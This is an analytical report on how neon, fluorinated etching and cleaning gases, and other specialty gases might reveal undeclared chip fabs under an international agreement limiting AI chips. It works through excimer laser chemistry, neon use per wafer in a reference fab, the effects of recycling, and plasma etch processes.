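# Neon, fluorinated gases and other specialty gases as indicators of chip factory activity

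## The detection problem and the gases a chip factory uses

Semiconductor factories, usually called fabs, make computer chips on thin discs of silicon known as wafers. Nearly every step uses a gas. Neon fills the lasers that print circuit patterns. Gases containing fluorine cut those patterns into the wafer and clean the machines. Other gases react to form the solid films that make up the circuit.

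The same gases may be useful in arms control. Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI systems. A government that signed one would want to know whether another was running an unreported fab. Such a fab would have to obtain gases and dispose of what was left, and either activity might reveal it.

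### Why an agreement would need to find undeclared fabs

Most of the proposals rely on counting chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre, and would halt production wherever tracking was not feasible. But the count would miss chips from an undeclared fab, which could supply a state with processors for years while every declared chip stayed where inspectors expected it. The draft therefore extends monitoring from the plants to "key inputs", to prevent an unmonitored supply chain from forming.

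The nuclear precedent is not encouraging. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that safeguards designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency has investigated secret sites in four states, and its ordinary procedures did not start any of those investigations. It learned of the sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it was acting with exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

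Intelligence agencies would look first for buildings and power lines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of monitoring methods, rates satellite imagery as highly feasible for spotting the construction of fabs and data centres. It also warns that imagery may not distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings. Fabs pose the same problem, since from the air they too are large industrial buildings. Power records could also miss a sizeable plant, because a state could supply it without using the grid. Some aircraft carriers, for example, have reactors with an electrical output in the low hundreds of megawatts. The catalogue says it is unclear whether materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking, and leaves the question to future work.

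Gases have one clear advantage over machines as indicators of fab activity. A fab buys a machine once, possibly through intermediaries, and runs it for years, but it uses up gas with every wafer and keeps little in reserve. Carl Jackson, who has spent more than 25 years in the specialty gas trade, said in an interview with ChinaTalk, *The Chemistry of Chips*, that materials typically reach a fab with barely any safety stock, and that permits alone prevent fabs from storing large amounts of some of them. A state planning to hide a fab might build a bigger store.

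Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that fabs for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build covertly today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. As the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls, simpler fabs would be enough, and building one secretly would become feasible. Even then, they say, hidden data centres would be harder to find than hidden fabs.

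That argument is strong for the best chips, whose production depends on a handful of companies. It is weaker for a state that will accept slower chips and already has dozens of ordinary fabs among which another might go unnoticed. Secrecy on an industrial scale also has a precedent. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) disclosed a prototype chipmaking machine in Shenzhen that filled nearly a whole factory floor and had been complete since early that year. Its engineers worked under false names, and intermediary companies sometimes hid who was buying its parts. However, foreign intelligence services may have known about the machine earlier, and one laboratory is much easier to hide than a working fab that receives daily deliveries.

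### One wafer through the process

A chip has transistors in the surface of the silicon and layers of wiring above them. Jackson compares the chip to a 300-floor skyscraper, with the wafer as the foundation and everything above it built using gases. The fab repeats the same few operations for each layer, with different materials.

The cycle begins with deposition, in which a compound called a precursor flows into a sealed chamber and reacts to leave a solid film on the wafer. Silane (SiH₄) deposits silicon, or silicon nitride, an insulator, when combined with ammonia. Tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆) deposits the tungsten metal that connects transistors to their wiring.

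In the next step, lithography, the fab coats the film with a light-sensitive layer called resist, and a machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. In deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the light comes from an excimer laser, a pulsed ultraviolet laser whose gas is mostly neon. The neon stays inside the laser. A liquid developer then dissolves part of the resist, leaving the rest as a stencil.

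Etching removes the material the stencil leaves exposed. In another chamber, an electric field turns a fluorinated gas, such as carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄) or hexafluorobutadiene (C₄F₆), into a plasma. Fluorine from the plasma reacts with exposed silicon to form silicon tetrafluoride, a gas that pumps carry away. For some layers, the fab uses chlorine or hydrogen bromide instead.

Doping changes how the silicon conducts. Boron trifluoride, phosphine and arsine supply the boron, phosphorus and arsenic atoms that an implanter fires into the wafer, at speeds Jackson puts at 400 kilometres a second. Doping happens mostly while the fab forms the transistors. Deposition, lithography and etching continue through all the wiring above, so the amount of gas they use follows the number of layers more closely than the amount of dopant gas does.

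Deposition coats the chamber walls as well as the wafer, and flakes from the walls would ruin later wafers. Between runs, with no wafer in the chamber, the fab cleans the walls with nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃), whose fluorine turns the residue into gas. According to Jackson, every chipmaker uses NF₃.

### Bulk and specialty gases

The trade divides these materials by volume. Bulk gases, chiefly nitrogen, purge the equipment and keep air and moisture away from the wafers. A large fab needs more nitrogen than trucks could deliver, so a gas company builds an air separation unit next door, a plant that cools air to a liquid and splits it into its components. Jackson describes a tower 30 to 40 metres high, which can cost $50 million to $60 million or more and comes with a supply contract of 15 to 20 years. Gas infrastructure for a big complex can cost much more. The Compressed Gas Association,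 an American standards body, notes in *The Gases Behind the Chips* that in July 2026 Linde announced $1 billion of gas infrastructure, including new air separation units, for a single chipmaking site in Phoenix.

Specialty gases, which do the chemical work described above, arrive in cylinders and larger containers, often from several countries and mostly on contracts of about a year. Jackson counts roughly 60 distinct chemicals entering a fab, or about 120 products when several suppliers are involved. The market report from SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, covers 71 specialty gases, but it also covers solar cells, flat-panel displays and light-emitting diodes, so Jackson's count of 60 is the better guide to a single fab.

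All the gases together make up around 10% of the cost of a chip, according to Jackson. This is a rule of thumb in the trade that varies with the type of chip, and it is best taken as an order of magnitude. For detection, the differences in spending between gases matter more. A fab may spend only $100,000 a year on a gas it barely uses but cannot run without, and a search of payments could easily miss that purchase.

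### Three tests for an indicator

Sensitivity is how reliably an indicator responds when a fab is running. A gas is sensitive if its flow rises and falls with wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production in a given period. Nitrogen is probably not very sensitive, because a fab has to keep its equipment purged even when few wafers are moving through it. Gases that react on the wafer should do better, since an idle deposition chamber, for example, doesn't use silane.

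Specificity is how reliably the indicator avoids flagging sites that have no fab. The other industries in SEMI's report make high specificity hard to achieve, because display and solar factories buy many of the same gases. Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm inspectors. Suppose 1,000 legitimate sites and one undeclared fab buy a certain gas, and an indicator based on those purchases detects 90% of fabs but also flags 5% of legitimate sites. It would produce about 50 false alarms and at most one real discovery.

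The purity grade on an invoice may be a good clue that the buyer makes chips, even though the chemical's name alone reveals little. Industry makes hundreds of thousands of tonnes of hydrogen fluoride at about 99.9% purity, which Jackson says is good enough for almost every use except chips. Chipmakers want 99.9999% or better, and the whole semiconductor industry takes only a few thousand tonnes.

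Observability is whether an outsider can measure the flow of a gas. Nitrogen piped underground from the plant next door crosses no border, so it appears in no customs record, although the tower that makes it is in plain view. A cylinder of arsine may cross several borders, but it looks much like any other cylinder. Gas leaving a fab is also hard to measure, because exhaust treatment, known as abatement, destroys or captures part of it before it reaches the open air.

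### The reference fab

Whether anyone could notice a flow depends on its size, so a fixed example helps. The reference fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, each 300 millimetres across, and uses DUV lithography only. Its yearly throughput follows directly:

- 10,000 wafers × 12 months = 120,000 wafers
- π × (0.15 m)² ≈ 0.0707 m² of silicon per wafer
- 120,000 × 0.0707 m² ≈ 8,480 m², or about 8,500 m² of silicon

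Wafer area is a convenient measure because deposition and etching act on surfaces. For a given process, a fab that processes twice the wafer area needs roughly twice the gas.

This plant is modest by commercial standards, since the largest sites handle ten times as many wafers, but its output could still matter a great deal. A wafer has room for about 60 processors of 800 square millimetres, a typical size for a large AI chip. If one in three worked, the fab would make 2.4 million a year. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Chips made without the best equipment would be slower, and they would need high-bandwidth memory from another production line. But even if each chip ran at a quarter of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, a year's output would equal 600,000 H100s. The draft agreement would place any cluster above the equivalent of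 16 H100s under monitoring.

### Why the reference fab has no EUV machines

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light from a tin plasma and prints finer lines in one exposure than DUV can. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, at about $250 million each. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep them out of China, and ASML told Reuters that it has never sold one to a customer there. An agreement on AI chips would probably tighten such controls. Because ASML is the only seller and has few buyers, a missing EUV machine would be hard to explain.

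DUV machines are much more widespread. Reuters found older ASML lithography equipment in Chinese auction listings as recently as October 2025. The best DUV type, called immersion because water fills the gap between lens and wafer, prints features of the 28-nanometre class in one exposure and can reach the 7-nanometre class with multi-patterning, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Multi-patterning builds one fine layer from several exposures or from added deposition and etching steps. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that China has used it to approach the 5-nanometre class, but with larger chips, lower yields and longer manufacturing times. The extra steps also use more gas. The draft agreement counts any chip of the 28-nanometre class or finer as advanced, so an immersion machine reaches that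 threshold with a single exposure.

China has begun to build these machines itself. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported this in July 2026, and ChinaTechNews, repeating its report, named the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and ChangXin as the first customers. A month earlier, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) had predicted commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. The report and the forecast conflict less than they seem to, because *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at only five machines a year, against ASML's 130. Still, five a year might be enough to equip a small hidden fab over time, and no foreign supplier would have a record of the sale.

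Progress on EUV is much slower. The Shenzhen prototype had generated EUV light but made no working chips when Reuters described it, and James reported the same in August 2026. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled a 15-watt light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production. Specialists interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade.

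A prototype could produce its first working chip in 2028 or 2030 without contradicting Low and colleagues, who expect commercial-scale machines in the late 2030s. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019, although China already knows that the method works. It is therefore reasonable to assume a DUV-only fab into the early 2030s. If an undeclared fab gained access to EUV after that, neon would lose value as an indicator before the other gases did, because EUV exposure does not need an excimer laser.

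## Laser gases: how neon use follows lithography

A fab without EUV machines prints its finest layers with excimer lasers, so it needs neon for as long as it makes chips. The lasers contaminate the neon without using it up, and the fab replaces it to keep the light steady. The amount of neon a fab buys therefore depends on its laser settings and whether it recycles the gas, as well as on how many wafers it exposes.

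### How an excimer laser works

Argon and krypton are noble gases, whose atoms hardly ever bond with others. An excimer laser makes them bond with fluorine for a few billionths of a second:

1. A fan blows the gas mixture between two long electrodes in a sealed chamber, at three to five times atmospheric pressure.
2. A pulse of about 20,000 volts drives electrons through the gas. They knock electrons off some argon atoms, leaving positive ions, and split fluorine molecules into atoms and negative ions.
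3. An argon ion and a fluorine ion join to form argon fluoride, provided that a third atom is there to carry away the surplus energy.
4. The new molecule sheds its remaining energy as ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and falls apart.

Krypton fluoride works the same way and emits light at 248 nanometres, which fabs use for coarser layers. The molecules break up as soon as they emit light, so hardly any remain to absorb it, and the light can build up into a strong beam.

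Neon supplies the third atom in step 3. Cacouris and Rausa, in *How One Light Source Manufacturer Overcame The 2015 Neon Crisis*, explain why the laser maker Cymer could not find a substitute. The gas must help the molecules form without reacting with fluorine. Helium does not react with fluorine, but it makes the laser much less efficient. *Automatic gas control system for a gas discharge laser*, a Cymer patent by Rule, Morton and colleagues (2005), gives the mixture for an argon fluoride laser as 3% to 4% argon, 0.1% fluorine and 96% to 97% neon. In a krypton fluoride laser, the neon share is about 99%.

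### Why fabs replace the gas

Fluorine runs short first because it reacts with the electrodes and chamber walls, even when they are made of resistant materials such as nickel-coated aluminium. In the argon fluoride laser that Rule and colleagues describe, fluorine falls from about 0.10% of the gas to 0.09% within one to a few hours. The controller raises the voltage to keep the pulses equally strong, but the laser needs fresh fluorine before the voltage reaches its limit.

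Impurities build up at the same time. Some come from the fluorine reactions. Others, chiefly oxygen and water, seep in past the seals, according to Matsunaga and Abe (2008), in *Excimer laser device, laser gas exchange method*. Adding fluorine does not remove them, so the laser has to expel some of its old gas, which is mostly neon.

Matsunaga and Abe worked out how much gas this takes. Suppose the chamber holds gas at pressure Ps. The laser adds fresh gas until the pressure has risen by Pr, then vents gas until it is back at Ps. Each exchange leaves behind a fraction Ps / (Ps + Pr) of the impurities. If new impurities cost the laser k millijoules of pulse energy per hour, and an exchange takes place every α hours, the total loss eventually settles at

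A = k × α × Ps / Pr

The gas exchanged per hour is Pr / α, which equals k × Ps / A. Neon use therefore rises with the rate of contamination and falls with the energy loss the operator will tolerate. A fab that accepts twice the loss can expose the same number of wafers with half the neon.

### Refills and injections

There are two ways to renew the gas. A refill empties the chamber and fills it again. The laser cannot fire during a refill, so the scanner, the machine that moves the wafer under the light, must stop too. An injection adds a little fresh gas while the laser keeps running.

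Injections account for nearly all the neon used. Cacouris and Rausa say refills, which replace all the gas in the laser, are a very small part of total gas use because laser makers have stretched the time between them. In Rule and colleagues' work, the laser was refilled every 5 to 10 days. *System and Method for Controlling Gas Concentration* (Riggs, 2012), a later Cymer patent, reports that earlier lasers needed a refill after about 1 billion pulses, while a test laser ran for more than 4 billion. Fabs usually schedule refills by the calendar or the pulse count, with a wide safety margin, so a lightly used laser often gets new gas before it needs it.

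How often a laser needs gas injections depends mostly on how many pulses it fires. In the two-chamber laser Riggs describes, one chamber sets the wavelength precisely, the other amplifies the light, and each receives an injection about every million pulses. Time also matters, because fluorine keeps reacting and air keeps seeping in while the laser is idle. The controller in the older patent could start an injection after 3 million pulses, after six hours without firing, or when the voltage had risen too far.

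The two patents that allow a comparison differ on how much gas an idle laser needs. Rule and colleagues give figures for a krypton fluoride laser that fires up to 1,000 times a second. It used about 180 cubic centimetres of fluorine mixture an hour when firing continuously, 10 when idle with the fan running, and 5 when idle with the fan off. So this laser used about 3% to 6% as much gas idle as it did firing continuously. *Excimer laser apparatus and excimer laser system* (Abe, Ohta and colleagues, 2016), a patent from Cymer's Japanese rival Gigaphoton, describes a controller that exchanges gas less often as the firing rate drops. Below a set rate, 20% of the maximum in their example, the interval between exchanges stays the same.

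### Neon use in the reference fab

A fab's yearly neon use has a part that depends on pulses and a part that depends on time:

neon = (pulses per exposure × exposures per wafer × wafers × gas replaced per pulse) + (lasers × hours × gas replaced per hour whatever the firing rate)

An exposure here means one pass of a whole wafer through the scanner. The scanner prints the wafer in rectangular fields of up to 26 by 33 millimetres, and a 300-millimetre wafer holds about 100 of them, counting incomplete ones at the edge. Each field normally takes one burst of laser pulses. Rule and colleagues mention bursts of about 300 pulses, so one exposure takes about 30,000. New machines may need fewer, since *ArF Immersion Lithography Supports High Volume* reports that faster scanning has cut the pulses per exposure.

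The gas replaced per pulse is harder to find. Laser makers advertise percentage savings and seldom give litres. Cymer's total saving offers a way in. Cacouris and Rausa put it at more than 70 million litres a year, and they count about 2,500 Cymer lasers in more than 150 fabs, which makes roughly 28,000 litres saved per laser. What each laser still used depends on how large a share that was:

- If the saving was 50%, a laser used 56,000 litres a year before and 28,000 after.
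- If it was 30%, a laser used 93,000 litres before and 65,000 after.
- If it was 75%, a laser used 37,000 litres before and 9,000 after.

Cymer announced savings of 30% to 75%, depending on the laser type and software version, so 50% is a reasonable middle value. Riggs equates a billion pulses with a little less than a month of typical use and 4 billion with a little more than three months, which comes to about 14 billion pulses a year. Dividing 28,000 litres by 14 billion pulses gives 2 litres of neon per million pulses. This figure already includes the time-based part, because it comes from annual totals.

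The number of exposures depends on the chip. Suppose that a chip of the 28-nanometre class needs 40 excimer exposures, and that a 7-nanometre-class chip made by multi-patterning needs 80. For the reference fab:

- 120,000 wafers × 40 exposures × 30,000 pulses = 144 billion pulses a year
- 144 billion pulses × 2 litres per million = 288,000 litres
- with 80 exposures, 576,000 litres

The reference fab would thus use about 300,000 to 600,000 litres of neon a year in roughly 10 to 20 lasers, or 2.4 to 4.8 litres per wafer. Using the extreme values for gas per laser widens the annual range to 100,000 to 1.3 million litres.

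World demand provides a rough check. In late 2015 Fukuda, of Gigaphoton, put annual neon production at 400 million litres, about 75 million short of demand, and lithography's share of demand at about 70%, or some 330 million litres. At 56,000 litres each, Cymer's lasers would have used 140 million of that, which seems low for the company with the most lasers in use, so the true figure per laser may have been higher. On the other hand, if the world's chipmakers processed roughly 6.7 million square metres of silicon that year, lithography used about 50 litres per square metre, and the reference fab's 8,500 square metres would need 420,000 litres. That is less than the 580,000 to 1.15 million litres that the per-laser method gives for the period before the savings. Part of the gap probably reflects the many simpler chips in the world total, which need fewer excimer exposures. The first check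 suggests that the per-laser estimate is too low and the second that it is too high, and neither is precise enough to narrow the range.

The reference fab would use only 50 to 100 bottles of neon a year, each holding 6,000 litres, which is at most 0.15% of world production in 2015. The cost has varied much more than the volume. Fukuda reports that a bottle of this size rose from about $1,000 to $6,000, so a year's supply would have cost $50,000 to $100,000 before the shortage and six times as much afterwards. Nobody could detect the neon once the fab had vented it, because air already contains about 18 parts per million of neon and the fab would release only a few hundred cubic metres over a year.

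### When production slows

The larger the share of neon use that depends on time rather than production, the less closely neon use tracks a fab's output. If a fab halves its wafer starts, its neon use drops by 45% when that share is 10%, but by only 25% when the share is 50%.

The second case is quite possible. A laser firing 6,000 times a second continuously would produce about 190 billion pulses a year, so Riggs's typical laser averages about 7% of its maximum. That is well below the 20% at which the controller in Gigaphoton's example stops lengthening the interval. Under such a controller, a laser that ran steadily at 7% would exchange as much gas as one running at 20%, and halving its pulses would not change that amount. Real lasers alternate between busy and idle hours, so the effect would be weaker but in the same direction.

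Neon use is therefore better evidence that lithography lasers are running than it is of how many wafers they expose. It may be enough to find an undeclared fab, but it probably isn't enough to check whether a declared fab has reported its output honestly, unless inspectors can also read the pulse counters on the lasers.

### Multi-patterning and EUV

At 2 litres per million pulses, each exposure uses about 60 cubic centimetres of neon per wafer. A fab that builds one fine layer from two or three exposures uses two or three times as much neon for it. This is why the 80-exposure chip in the estimate above needs twice the neon of the 40-exposure chip, and why a state without EUV machines would tend to use a lot of neon per wafer.

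Some kinds of multi-patterning add little to neon use. In self-aligned double patterning, the fab exposes a layer once, deposits a film along the sides of the printed lines and etches away the original lines, which leaves twice as many lines. The fab may need another exposure to trim the pattern, but most of the additional gas goes into deposition and etching. Two fabs that make similar chips can therefore use rather different amounts of neon, and an analyst could not predict a fab's use closely from the class of chip alone.

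EUV, by contrast, reduces neon use. Suppose a fab that needs 80 excimer exposures moves ten layers to EUV, and each EUV exposure replaces three excimer exposures. The fab then needs only 50 excimer exposures, and its neon use falls by more than a third. Fabs with EUV machines still use some neon because they print their coarser layers with excimer lasers.

An EUV machine uses a lot of hydrogen instead. Edwards, a maker of vacuum equipment, puts the flow at around 600 litres a minute. At that rate, a machine running all year would use about 315 million litres, close to the total neon demand of lithography in 2015. Hydrogen would still be a poor indicator, because many industries use it in bulk and a fab can make it on site or reuse it. Edwards has developed a system to recover hydrogen for reuse, which is running on the 300-millimetre pilot line of the Belgian research centre imec.

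### Software that saves neon

Since the neon flow depends on how much contamination the operator will accept, a laser maker can reduce neon use by controlling the laser better. Before the 2015 shortage, Gigaphoton (2014) announced a function called eTGM that cut neon use by about half in its argon fluoride immersion lasers. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Gigaphoton unveils new function that enables 50% reduction of neon gas consumption*, the function monitors the state of the laser and adjusts how much gas it injects and discharges. Fabs could add it to lasers already in use. Laser Focus World's *Gigaphoton launches "Neon Gas Rescue Program" to address shortage* (2015) reports a smaller saving of 25% for two older types, krypton fluoride lasers and argon fluoride lasers without immersion.

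Cymer followed under pressure from the shortage. Within weeks it had temporary settings that cut neon use by about 30%, with some loss of efficiency. It then tested new control software on more than 40 machines in a dozen fabs. Such a change would normally take six to nine months of trials on a few machines, but Cymer finished by July 2015 and offered the software to all customers from September. Laser Focus World's *Cymer second-generation lithography lasers reduce neon consumption* (2015) reports that the software saves about 50% of the neon in argon fluoride lasers and 30% in krypton fluoride lasers, and that a second version, announced that December, would save up to 75% in argon fluoride lasers.

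Cymer expected to save 70 million litres of neon a year, which is about 21% of lithography's demand in 2015 and close to the entire shortfall of 75 million litres that Fukuda reported. The projection assumed that customers would adopt the software widely. SPIE's later *Supplying noble gases for photonics in war time* reports that laser makers had cut neon use by 25% to 70%, so fabs do seem to have achieved savings on this scale.

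The speed of the drop in neon use matters as much for detection as its size. An analyst following a fab's neon purchases through 2015 could have seen them halve within a few months while the fab kept making as many chips as before. Any ratio of neon to wafers therefore needs a date and a software version. Declared fabs could supply both. Along with eTGM, Gigaphoton released a monitoring function that shows gas consumption in real time, and inspectors could use such readings to work out the current ratio for each type of laser. The ratio might not apply to an undeclared fab with home-built lasers, which could lack the newer software and use considerably more neon.

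### Recycling

Recycling reduces the neon that a fab has to buy, and it could save much more than software that reduces the flow of neon through the laser. The used gas is still more than 95% neon, according to Cacouris and Rausa. A recycling system filters out the fluorine, removes the other impurities, restores the right proportions and returns the gas to the laser.

Where the gas is recycled affects what an outside observer can see. In 2015 some fabs planned to bottle their used gas and send it back to the supplier, which would leave a record of shipments in both directions, while a system inside the fab would leave no such record. Both large laser makers developed in-fab systems. In 2016 Gigaphoton began field trials of hTGM, a unit that connects directly to as many as five lasers. It recycled 85% of the gas from five krypton fluoride lasers in these trials, and 92% in an in-house test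 with one argon fluoride laser. *Advances in DUV light source sustainability* (Roman, Kanawade and colleagues, 2017) describes a Cymer system that could supply up to 90% of the neon for several argon fluoride lasers.

Chipmakers were slow to install neon recycling systems. KED Global's *SK Hynix, TEMC develop industry’s first neon gas recycling technology* (2024) reported that chipmakers were still releasing used neon into the air, eight years after Gigaphoton's first trials. Neon had become cheaper after the 2015 shortage, which probably gave them less reason to recycle it until the war in Ukraine disrupted supply again in 2022.

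Interest in neon recycling has since grown. The Korean memory maker SK hynix announced in April 2024 that it had developed a recycling process with the gas company TEMC. It reported a recovery rate of 72.7%, the product of its emission, capture and purification rates, and aimed for 77%. Reaching that target would cut neon purchases from 27.3% of use to 23%, a reduction of nearly a sixth. Samsung planned to start using recycled neon in 2025, according to KED Global. The specialty gas supplier EFC developed another system with the laser maker Cymer. The American Chemistry Council's *EFC’s Innovative Neon Gas Recycling System Advances Sustainability in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that Cymer has certified the recycled gas for its lasers. This removes one obstacle, since fabs are reluctant to put gas into a laser without the maker's approval.

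None of these announcements gives the number of lasers connected, so it is hard to judge how common recycling has become. SK hynix planned only to reach "material evaluation", the third of five stages, for neon and nine other materials by 2025. Recycling is probably growing at the largest Korean companies, but it is not safe to assume that most fabs do it.

SK hynix also expected to save 40 billion won, or about $30 million, a year on neon in one fab of its planned complex at Yongin, which allows another check on neon use per wafer. Cymer valued its 70 million litres at more than $200 million, or nearly $3 a litre. At that price, SK hynix would save about 10 million of the 14 million litres the fab would otherwise use each year. If the fab processed 200,000 wafers a month, the 14 million litres would come to about 6 litres per wafer, slightly above the range for the reference fab. The agreement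 may be partly luck, because SK hynix based its estimate on 2022 prices that it did not state.

The effect on the reference fab's purchases is simple to calculate, starting from the 300,000 to 600,000 litres that pass through its lasers each year:

| Share of neon recovered | Litres bought per year | Bottles of 6,000 litres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000–600,000 | 50–100 |
| 50% | 150,000–300,000 | 25–50 |
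| 75% | 75,000–150,000 | 13–25 |
| 90% | 30,000–60,000 | 5–10 |

At 90% recovery, the fab would need a new bottle only every five to ten weeks. Savings from software and recycling also compound. If software cut a laser's use by 75%, from 56,000 litres a year to 14,000, 90% recovery would reduce the amount the fab had to buy to 1,400 litres, one-fortieth of the original.

Commercial fabs recycle neon when it saves them money. The operators of an undeclared fab would have a stronger reason to recycle, which is to avoid detection, and they could afford to do it at a loss. They could also stockpile neon beforehand, because it is inert and keeps indefinitely. One lorry could carry 100 bottles, enough to last the reference fab 10 to 20 years with 90% recovery. An unexplained flow of neon is therefore a reason for an inspector to look further, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that there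 is no undeclared fab.

### The other gases in the mix

Argon is not a useful indicator because it makes up almost 1% of the air, and fabs and many other industries already use it in bulk. Xenon is far rarer, but the lasers need so little that a fab could buy several years' supply in one small cylinder. *System for reclaiming, rebalancing and recirculating laser gas mixtures* (Vininski and Scott, 2018) gives a concentration of about 10 parts per million for an argon fluoride laser, which works out at 3 to 6 litres of xenon a year for the whole reference fab. Fabs that recycle laser gas still need xenon. The patent *Laser gas regenerating apparatus and electronic device manufacturing method* (2022) describes a unit that adds it back to the recycled gas.

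Krypton is more informative, but only when considered alongside argon. It makes up about 1% of the gas in krypton fluoride lasers and is absent from the standard argon fluoride mixture. If a supplier's records showed which mixture a customer bought, an analyst could tell what kind of lithography the customer was doing. A fab would need immersion machines, which run on argon fluoride, to make chips of the 28-nanometre class or finer. Buying either mixture does not prove that the customer has a fab, because eye surgeons and manufacturers of small parts also use excimer lasers.

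A laser gas can lose all its value as an indicator, as helium did. Lithography lasers once used helium to flush their optical parts, and used more of it than neon. *Gigaphoton Develops Helium-Free Laser Purge Process* (2014) put helium use at 80,000 to 160,000 litres per laser per year. The announcement also introduced a process that uses nitrogen instead, and by 2017 Roman and colleagues had reported results from Cymer lasers that needed no helium either.

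Fluorine may be the most useful indicator among the minor gases, because the laser consumes it. Suppliers deliver it as a mixture of about 1% fluorine with argon or krypton, and the rest is neon. In the main system that Vininski and Scott describe, recycled gas replaces the fluorine-free bottle, but the fluorine mixture still comes from outside. The chamber needs 0.1% fluorine, so at least a tenth of the incoming gas has to be this mixture. That may be one reason the best published recovery rates are close to 90%. Even with recycling, the reference fab needs 30,000 to 60,000 litres a year of this mixture, which is made specifically for excimer lasers.

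A determined operator could shrink that flow too. Vininski and Scott also describe a version of the recycling system that blends in fluorine from a cylinder containing up to 20% fluorine. The reference fab needs only 300 to 600 litres of pure fluorine a year to maintain the concentration in its lasers. At 20%, that would be 1,500 to 3,000 litres of mixture, less than one neon bottle holds.

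## Etching, cleaning and deposition gases: what use and emissions reveal

The gases that etch films, clean chambers and build up layers break apart as they work, so a fab has to keep replacing them. Their consumption should therefore follow production more closely than consumption of neon, which a fab can clean and reuse. Some of the gas also escapes into the air, where an outsider might measure it.

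### How plasma frees fluorine

An etch chamber contains a plasma, a gas in which some atoms have lost electrons. An electric field accelerates the loose electrons until they break the gas molecules they hit. *Cross Sections for Electron Collisions with NF3* (2018) describes two ways electrons break up nitrogen trifluoride. A slow electron, with an energy of about 1 electronvolt, can attach to the molecule, which then splits and releases a negative fluorine ion. A faster electron can knock a fluorine atom loose without attaching. The remaining fragments, NF₂ and NF, can break up in the same way, so one molecule can supply up to three fluorine atoms.

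Fluorine removes silicon and its compounds because the product is a gas:

- silicon: Si + 4F → SiF₄
- silicon dioxide: SiO₂ + 4F → SiF₄ + O₂

Silicon dioxide, the insulator between a chip's wires, is essentially glass and very stable. To break it down, fluorine requires energy from plasma ions striking the surface, and carbon in the etching gas to carry the oxygen away as carbon monoxide or carbon dioxide. *PFAS-Containing Fluorochemicals Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing Plasma-Enabled Etch and Deposition* (2023), a paper by the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium, an industry group on persistent fluorinated compounds, reports no known substitute for fluorocarbon gases in this role.

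### Why deep holes need carbon-rich gases

The electric field above the wafer drives ions straight down, but fluorine atoms carry no charge and move in every direction. On their own, they would etch the sides of a hole as well as the bottom. Carbon-containing fragments such as CF₂ protect the sides by forming a thin film, similar to Teflon, on every surface in the hole. The ions keep removing this film at the bottom, where they land, but rarely hit it on the walls.

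The less fluorine a gas contains relative to carbon, the more film it forms. Carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄) has four fluorine atoms per carbon atom and leaves little film. Octafluorocyclobutane (C₄F₈) has two, and hexafluorobutadiene (C₄F₆) has one and a half. The film also makes the etching selective. Silicon dioxide releases oxygen as it breaks down, and this oxygen burns off the film. On silicon or silicon nitride, the film thickens and slows the etching. Too much film would clog the hole, so fabs usually add oxygen.

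Gases that contain hydrogen, such as CHF₃, CH₂F₂ and CH₃F, have a similar effect because hydrogen captures some of the fluorine. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2021), fabs use these three mainly for etching and very little for cleaning.

Memory makers etch the deepest holes. In 3D NAND, the flash memory used for storage, a single hole passes through more than 100 layers. Logic chips, which do the computing, have shallower holes but need a growing number of etching steps. Self-aligned patterning multiplies the etch steps for a fine layer by two, four or more, and the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium reports that gas use rises in proportion. This technique adds little to neon use, so a state that made fine chips without EUV could use it to limit its extra demand for neon, but would need more etching gas.

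### How NF₃ cleans a chamber

Cleaning uses gas much faster than etching. The consortium gives flows of tens to hundreds of cubic centimetres a minute for etching and several litres a minute for cleaning.

From the 1980s, fabs cleaned their chambers with CF₄ and hexafluoroethane (C₂F₆), much of which passed through intact. Both gases trap heat thousands of times more effectively than carbon dioxide, and CF₄ stays in the air for about 50,000 years. Under pressure to cut emissions, chipmakers first tried related gases that needed no new pipes, then moved to NF₃, which breaks up more easily.

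Most of the benefit comes from remote plasma cleaning. A separate unit splits the NF₃ before it reaches the deposition chamber, and the fluorine atoms flow in and react with the residue on the walls. In the older in-situ method, the plasma forms inside the deposition chamber and breaks up less of the gas. Advanced chips require more deposition steps and therefore more cleaning. The consortium cites a projection that total process steps rise about 2.5-fold from the 28-nanometre class to the 3-nanometre class. It attributes most of the resulting growth in emissions to additional deposition and the NF₃ cleaning that follows it.

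NF₃ use per wafer can also fall while production stays the same. Sensors that detect when the chamber walls are clean let a fab stop the gas flow earlier, much as better laser control reduced neon use.

### Tungsten, silicon and dopant gases

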